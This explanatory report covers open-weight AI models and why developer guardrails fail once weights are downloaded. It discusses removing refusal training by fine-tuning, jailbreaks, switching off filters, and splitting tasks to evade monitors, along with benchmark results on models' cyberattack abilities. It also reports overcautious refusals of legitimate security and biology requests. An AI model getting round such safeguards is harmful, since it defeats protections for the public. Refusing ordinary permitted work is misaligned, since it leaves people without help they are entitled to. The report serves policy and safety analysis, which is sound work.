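# Unprotected AI models and the limits of frontier guardrails

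## Which protections disappear when a model leaves its provider's servers?

Guardrails are the measures AI companies take to stop people from misusing their models. A company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, runs filters around it, watches how customers use it, and closes the accounts of people who break its rules. Most of these measures depend on the model running on computers the company controls, which users reach over the internet. But some developers publish their models for anyone to download. A downloaded copy lacks most of the guardrails, and the user can remove much of the rest.

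Anyone judging the risk has to answer two questions. The first is whether an unprotected model (one that never had effective guardrails, or has lost them) makes everyone else's guardrails pointless, since a person refused by one company can use the unprotected model instead. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall presents the growing popularity of Chinese downloadable models as a sign that safeguards controlled by developers have limits. The second is whether people can hide a task from every company's monitor by splitting it across several models, so that each company sees only a harmless-looking part. Both answers depend on which protections are built into a model and which are added around it.

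### What a download contains

A language model consists of code that specifies a series of calculations and the numbers used in them, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit what the developer wants. The weights then hold everything the model has learned, including its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to decline certain requests. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also change what it does by training it further on examples they choose, which is called fine-tuning.

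People can use a closed model only through its provider's service or one that the provider authorises. They send in text and get text back, but they don't get the model's weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names the Chinese models GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the capable ones. Some open-weight models need specialised hardware, and others are small enough to run on a personal device.

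The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access to a model. At the lowest, nobody outside the company can use the model. The next three are access through an app, access through an API (an interface by which other software sends requests), and access through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model without holding the weights. The remaining three all give users the weights, but differ in what else comes with them and on what terms.

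Customers can also override a closed model's guardrails through a fine-tuning API, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models.) But the provider still runs the altered model and can inspect it or shut it off.

Most open-weight models are not open source in the strict sense, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wrote a separate one for AI because machine-learning systems include data, settings and weights as well as code. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the full code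 for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta's Llama models don't qualify because their licence restricts use and Meta published the code for running them but not for training them.

The distinction matters little for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more for scrutiny, because outsiders who have only the weights cannot directly check what the developer included in the training data or left out.

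### The layers, from training to withdrawal

Companies stack several guardrails because each one has weaknesses, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls defence in depth. The table lists the layers in the order they take effect.

| Layer | Who operates it | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer, before training | Remains, though a user can supply what is missing |
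| Refusal training | Developer, before release | Remains until someone trains it away |
| Input and output filters | Provider, on every request | Absent unless the user chooses to run them |
| Monitoring of conversations and accounts | Provider, during and after use | Absent |
| Identity checks | Provider, before granting access | Absent, unless a download site or hosting company adds its own |
| Bans | Provider, after finding misuse | Absent |
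| Withdrawal of the model | Provider, sometimes on a government's order | Impossible for existing copies |

Filtering the training data is the most durable of these protections. If a developer leaves out hazardous texts, the model never learns what they contain, and a user cannot reactivate an ability it never acquired. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the strongest defences for open-weight models. However, a user can still give the model the missing documents while it is running. Developers also do not yet know well which texts produce which abilities, so they are partly guessing at what to remove.

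In refusal training, the developer shows the model examples and ratings of good and bad answers until it declines harmful requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so every copy has it, but someone who holds a copy can remove it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with access to the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the job onerous. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally, as happened in experiments cited by Tse and colleagues that used ordinary, harmless datasets.

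Some of a modern model's refusals also depend on information that only its provider has. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, OpenAI trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. If the weights ran on a private machine, the model would still have this training, but nobody would set the flag that triggers the stricter behaviour.

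Filters are software separate from the model, so they are not part of the weights that a developer publishes. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different filters. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are additional AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the main model from answering. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to collect the model's answers to train a competitor. When a classifier fired, which happened in under 5% of sessions, an older and less capable model replied instead. Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity filters removed, and Anthropic described it as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. In Anthropic's tests, which did not include attempts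 at evasion, the filters kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, anyone who downloaded them would have had something close to Mythos 5.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a filter alongside the weights. Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable but trivial for users to switch off. Tse and colleagues argue that they still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated abusers and give honest developers something to build on. But they don't stop someone who intends to misuse the model and knows how to run it without the filter.

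A filter checks each request as it arrives, while monitoring can cover a whole conversation or an account's history, which requires keeping records. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic for Mythos-class models, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. Bengio and colleagues caution that some forms of misuse are hard to detect even for a provider that can monitor its traffic. Once a model is downloaded, its developer cannot see patterns of abuse or trace a harmful act back to a user. The developer has only indirect evidence, such as altered versions that people post publicly or abuse of comparable closed models.

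Providers use identity checks to decide who gets access. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners and planned a similar programme for biologists. A website that offers weights for download could also check who is downloading them, but not who later receives a copy from those people. Providers can also ban users who misuse a model. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, once the company finds a serious enough offence it aims to revoke access immediately, which may include disabling the account, banning the same person's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. A ban works because the user depends on the provider for each answer, so it has no effect on someone running the model at home.

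However, many people use open-weight models through commercial hosting companies, which can filter content, keep records and ban customers much as the provider of a closed model does. Tse and colleagues regard hosting companies and download sites as the main places where identity checks and monitoring could still happen. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can move the same model to another host or to their own hardware.

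### Repair and recall

When someone finds a way around a closed model's guardrails, the provider can respond because every request passes through its machines. It can add a new filter in front of the model or replace the weights with a retrained version. The change applies to every user's next request, and users don't have to install it and can't refuse it. OpenAI, for example, retested GPT-6 Astra against bypasses found in earlier rounds of testing. Providers can also loosen guardrails after release. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with deliberately overcautious filters and intended to narrow them as it learned which harmless requests they caught.

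Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on their machines, and the people most interested in the flaw are the least likely to want the correction. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this for downloaded copies of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which by the time of the paper was being downloaded over three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face.

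In a more drastic case in June 2026, days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including, as Fortune (2026) reported, the company's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone on 12 June. Identity checks on ordinary customers were evidently thin even at a leading closed provider. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the order was prompted by a report from Amazon on a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Access returned on 1 July.

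That order to one company took a model away from all its users at once. No company could carry out such an order for a model whose weights have been published. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls can then work only at certain chokepoints.

Bengio and colleagues consider taking a model off the big download sites a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But removal does not affect copies that people have stored privately or posted elsewhere, and a motivated person needs only one of those. Altered versions spread in the same way, so one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and share the result with many people who could not have done it themselves.

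Stealing a closed model's weights would remove the same protections as publishing them. The stolen copy would keep only the protections built in during training, and on average it would be more capable than an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

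### Why developers and users want open weights

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set downloadable models apart: more people can get them, users can customise them more, users can run and adapt them locally, the developer cannot revoke access, and the developer cannot monitor use. All five follow from the file being on the user's machine, so it would be hard to keep the first three without the last two.

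Privacy is the most obvious benefit. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own premises without sending data back to the developer. Developers can also adapt open-weight models, and have fine-tuned them for minority languages that large companies neglect and for narrow jobs such as drafting legal documents or taking medical notes. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and published weights let people who can't afford that build on the result.

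Researchers, including those who work on safety, also need weights. Some studies of how a model reaches its answers require direct access to its internal calculations, which an API does not give. AISI says this includes some of its own research. With the weights, outsiders can also test a developer's claims, and security teams can adapt a model for defence on their own systems.

Open weights also give users independence from a single supplier. AISI describes them as a dependable base that providers cannot change or discontinue. Anthropic's customers lost access to a product between 12 June and 1 July through no fault of their own. An organisation running an open-weight model on its own hardware could not have lost it that way, because nobody can recall released weights, even if the model is dangerous.

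Whether these benefits outweigh the risk depends on what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues judge that they may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Tse and colleagues cite that judgement but omit the condition about capability, which open-weight models near the frontier may not meet.

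## Why do models without protections remain available?

Unprotected models come from four sources. Some developers release models that refuse few requests. Users alter other models so that they no longer refuse. Developers also publish base models, which never went through refusal training. And models from earlier years, when developers did less to prevent misuse, remain in use. One model can belong to several groups. For example, someone may have altered an old model that already refused little. Separating the groups is still useful because training future models to refuse more would shrink only the first.

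### Models that refuse little from the start

Two organisations have tested the refusals of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a US government body that tests AI models.)

The other tester, the safety nonprofit SaferAI, gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and a set of biology tasks with both legitimate and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic that SaferAI used for comparison, refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. The Next Web does not give the number of tasks or their wording, though, and CAISI's results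 suggest that wording greatly affects whether a model refuses.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 single cyber requests that CAISI wrote with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals), and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave the model 10 longer tasks with no stated malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. In these, it had to work by itself, over as many as 300 messages, to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with offensive work when the request isn't overtly malicious. That probably explains SaferAI's result too. But security teams also build such attacks to prove that a flaw is serious, so failing to refuse these tasks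 is not always a mistake.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI scored whether the models complied and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether their answers were correct.

CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It used the American models through their hosted services, with the filters that ordinary customers meet, but it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models and ran them on its own servers with no filters added. It warns that Z.AI's hosted service might give different results. The comparison is therefore a fair measure of what a person misusing each model would face, but a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. SaferAI's comparison may have the same problem, because The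 Next Web does not say whether Opus 4.7 itself refused the requests or a filter stopped them first. *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deliberately uses this unequal set-up to simulate what a motivated person could do with each model.

Filters can account for much of a closed model's caution. *RefusalBench*, a benchmark of prompts about biological research, covered 19 models in May 2026 and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical prompts. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for models reached through Anthropic's service, although a more cautious calculation gives a range of 6 to 78. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety-policy code, which suggests that they came from something in the access route rather than from the weights.

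Jurisdiction did not predict refusals in the May 2026 tests, so it would be wrong to conclude that Chinese developers in general release models that refuse little. *RefusalBench* shows that, among the nine models that reliably refused clearly dangerous prompts, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 also refused 91% of the harmless ones, while the American closed model Grok 4.20 refused 3%.

Open-weight models as a group still refuse fewer dangerous biology questions than the most cautious closed models. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested 52 models from 10 developers with a benchmark called BioTIER. The paper *BioTIER* (2026) divides biology into a narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, a wider set that only verified scientists should get help with, and related biology that models should discuss with anyone. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity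 Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the least cautious model refused under 10% of questions in the two restricted sets, while the most cautious refused almost all of them, a rate no open-weight model came close to.

Some of the demand for models that refuse less is legitimate, and a developer that trains its model to refuse everything suspicious will lose those users to one that doesn't. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI, because closed models had failed to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a software team's request for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also refused the team's security requests. Biologists have the same problem. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline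 questions in BioTIER.

Z.AI took more care over its next model, GLM-5.3. In August 2026 the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.AI worked with vetted security partners during that time and then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify the model and pass it on. The delay gave the partners a two-week head start, and GLM-5.2 remained available throughout.

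### Altered models and base models

Removing a model's refusals takes little expertise or money, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe*. Hugging Face hosts thousands of altered versions of advanced open-weight models, which limits what any refusal test of an open-weight model can show. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 included no altered versions and covered only what a user can get by prompting, so CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

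A base model is the result of the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. The developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests, so nobody needs to alter it to remove refusals. Many developers publish the base model alongside the finished one, as Meta did with Llama 3.1, because researchers and companies want to do the later training themselves. A base model has most of the finished model's knowledge, and its only possible protection comes from leaving material out of the training data. But it is awkward to use, because it may respond to a question with more questions in the same style and never answer. For most people intent on misuse, an altered version of the finished model is probably easier to use.

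### What size adds once the refusals are gone

How dangerous an altered model is depends on the knowledge it contained before it was altered. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measured this in two families of open-weight models: five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

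They tested knowledge with nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, chosen as a stand-in for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. The questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To keep any refusals out of the score, the researchers counted whichever option the model rated most probable as its answer. They tested willingness separately, with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and another AI system judged whether each response complied. They then multiplied the two results:

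effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

The safety gap is the difference in this number between the model as released and the same model without its safeguards.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so refusal training had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. But it raised compliance with dangerous requests from typically under 5% in the released models to up to 95% in the altered ones. At 95% compliance, the score combining accuracy and compliance would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest, whereas most of the released models scored below 0.05. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose released version complied much more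 often than the other released Llama models. The gap between released and altered models also widened with size in the Qwen family.

The scores of the released models stayed roughly flat as size increased, because the larger models had more knowledge but also refused more reliably. A developer that tests only the version it plans to release could therefore conclude that its large model is no more dangerous than its small one. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers tested their models in any other way. CAISI notes that Z.AI published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2.

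These numbers are only a rough guide to real danger. Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that models may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, which would make the scores too high. Removing the safeguards also damaged some models. Some altered versions scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on ordinary trivia questions, though larger models lost less and other versions lost almost nothing. Two model families from 2024 are also a small sample. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because it requires only that larger models know more and that removing refusals leaves that knowledge in place.

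### Old models, downloaded and hosted

A model downloaded in 2023 still runs today with whatever refusals it had then, whereas a provider can add safeguards to an old closed model or, as Dombrowski and colleagues note, retire it. If an old closed model has lighter safeguards than its successors, the provider has chosen that, and may have good reason. When Fable 5's filters stop a request, Anthropic passes it to an older model, which makes sense only if the older model can do less harm with it.

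There is little evidence on how safeguards change with a model's age. The 52 models SecureBio tested dated back as far as 2022, and many of those that rarely refused were older or smaller. This is consistent with developers becoming more careful, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from the effects of size and differences between developers. It also doesn't show how any single provider treats its old models compared with its new ones.

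A closed model's release date can be a poor guide to its current safeguards. When SecureBio retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refusals of hazardous biology questions had risen from 46% to 74%, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Nearly all the refusals now came from a filter, whereas earlier they had come from the model itself. Providers also loosen safeguards. Refusals by xAI's Grok 4.7 fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November 2026. Within a week, the share of harmless and borderline questions that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it still refused almost all the hazardous ones.

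Newer models don't always refuse better. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it gave SecureBio an early variant with the biology filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that this variant rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Versions with full safeguards had always refused them, so customers would probably not have noticed the weakness. If OpenAI had been preparing to publish the weights, the model's own refusals would have been the only safeguard left, and the early variant mostly lacked them.

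### Why the fallback keeps improving

An old model is a weak tool on its own. It has less knowledge than a current one, its training data ends earlier, and it is more likely to drift off task in long exercises such as CAISI's 300-message ones. Most models from 2022 and 2023 probably add little to what a determined person could find with a search engine.

The older open-weight models that people can fall back on get better each year. In the summer of 2026, a two-year-old open-weight model meant Llama 3.1. In the summer of 2028, it will mean GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated about as capable overall as a closed model that OpenAI had released only six months before it. AISI found a similar lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

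Suppose a harmful task requires a fixed level of ability. Once any open-weight model reaches that level, people can keep a copy and use it for that task indefinitely, even if later models have stronger guardrails. They only need a model that is good enough for the task, not the best one available, and new open-weight releases give them more capable models to choose from.

The assumption that causing harm takes a fixed level of ability suits biology better than computer security. A pathogen's properties change little from year to year, so a model that could help someone produce it in 2026 could still do so in 2030. Software changes constantly, and defenders can use newer models to repair the flaws that an old model can find, which raises the ability an attacker needs. How well this protects people depends on how quickly defenders make the repairs. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues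 that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls that overstated because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

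## How far behind the frontier are the models anyone can download?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model reaching it. It is roughly how long an ability is available only behind guardrails before people can download an unprotected model that has it.

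### Measuring the lag

To measure the lag, researchers must compare models from different years on one scale. A single test rarely works for long, because scores soon rise from near zero to near perfect as new models come out. Researchers therefore combine many tests, using a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Exam boards use the same idea to compare students who sat different papers. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves a task half the time would then solve it about 91% of the time.

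The lag is then the difference between two dates:

capability lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as high

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, maintains a scale of this kind called the Epoch Capabilities Index. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, a closed model from August 2025, scores slightly lower, at 150.0. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from 18 November 2025, scores about 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level by then, which puts it about five months behind.

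Small errors in the scores can change the estimated lag a lot. The margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If its true score were 150, it would match GPT-5 and the lag would be more than eight months, but at 155 it would match Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and the lag would be about two and a half months. The average lag over several models is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

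Epoch AI estimates that the leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, in the first five months of 2026. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the 90% confidence interval for the newer gap as 7 to 11 points, so the apparent widening may be noise.

Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Eight points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Closed models improve in jumps, and each jump widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows gradually.

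### How AISI tests cyber ability

A general score is a poor measure of any particular dangerous ability, so AISI measures skill at cyberattacks separately. In July 2026 AISI published results from two kinds of test.

One set had 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years in the field, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

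The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. In "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and has to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

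GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the ranges, so AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls on a range, the cause is also hard to identify, since the model may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan.

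The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models being compared always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. For the price of one such task with Opus 4.5, an attacker could pay for more than 40 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated attempts can make up for some lack of skill, provided the model sometimes succeeds and failed attempts don't alert anyone.

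### Why the estimates differ

Several other estimates fall in or near the same range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on a version of Epoch's index built from cybersecurity tests. Another study measured how long human professionals take to do the hacking tasks that a model can complete in half of its attempts. According to a newsletter summary that 4o4 AI reposted, the study put GLM-5, Z.AI's February 2026 model, 5.7 months behind.

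| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| 4o4 AI, 2026 | Cyber, by length of task | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

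CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months. This does not conflict with the shorter estimates for GLM-5.2, because DeepSeek's model was also the weaker of the two in AISI's tests. An estimate for the best open-weight model shows what a well-informed attacker could use, and other models will usually lag further behind.

The lag also depends on the type of ability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar on cyber tasks to one from February 2026. Other models were weaker at cyber tasks. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 89.3% on a test of general knowledge, almost the same as GPT-5's 89.8%, but 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%.

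Even within cyber, whether a model ranks ahead of or behind its rivals can depend on the benchmark. When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, it reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws. Axios reported that this was higher than the scores of two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 scored lower than both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Benchmarks also show little difference between the best models once their scores approach full marks. Epoch AI found that this had hidden much of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview until harder cyber tests came out.

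Part of the disagreement comes from how people count the months. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 (157, from March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (162, from April). It describes this as the level of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier, counting back from October. But Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published its weights about two weeks later. Counting from release to release, as AISI does, gives a lag of roughly four to six months. The release-to-release figure shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up, while counting back from the current date shows how old the best downloadable ability is on that day. Some scores on the cyber index rest on only a few tests, so a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

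Testers also put different amounts of effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools. AISI did no special elicitation for the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Its comparison held up when it used its full set of 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task. But a test at release can't measure the improvements that people who hold the weights can make later.

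### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in July all predated a large jump in cyber ability. In AISI's spring tests, two closed models became the first to finish "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview did so in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

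Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, made it look as though they might not. AISI and CAISI tested it together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
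| "The Last Ones", average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws exploited to the point of running any code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |

Shen (2026) reports the 76.2%, an average for top US models, in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The bottom row matters most to an attacker, because someone who can run any code on a machine can generally take it over.

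These numbers describe the gap on one date, though, and a model can score far below the frontier while trailing it by only a short time. Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of its ten runs, about three months after the first model did. By then the best closed models were finishing it in six or seven runs out of ten. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their tests on it, and they based its overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' filters to measure their full ability, so the comparison reflects what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them.

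The Decoder offers a possible reason why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on cyber tests. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. If those outputs covered mostly general knowledge and programming, Kimi K3 would have learned less about hacking. This explanation is a hypothesis and depends on an allegation. If it is right, a closed provider's filters can also slow competitors' models from gaining an ability.

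Kimi K3's weakness in cyber did not last long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, about four and a half months after Claude Mythos 5, which had represented the closed frontier in June. The weights followed a few weeks later, in November. On 8 December AISI reported that the new model performed about as well as Mythos 5. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the lag behind the closed frontier has "broadly held".

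AISI used three new ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Both models worked with the same hacking tools and had no internet access. AISI disabled Mythos 5's safeguards but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through its API, and the model refused nothing. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

- In "Doing Life", the model starts inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and other standard protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed all 23 steps in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
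- In "Doing Life Advanced", the model starts outside the network without a password, and its only target is a vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though it reached step 21 of 23 in its best attempt, and the two models' average results were similar.
- "Zero Energy" has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and a security review found no known way in. Neither model completed an attack in 12 attempts. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

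A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

AISI made too few attempts to rule out modest differences between the two models. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The ranges were also easier than a real company's network because nobody was defending them and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill in which Kimi K3 had trailed furthest. That omission matters because Moonshot had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5 at moving through a network and still be well behind it at building new attacks on software.

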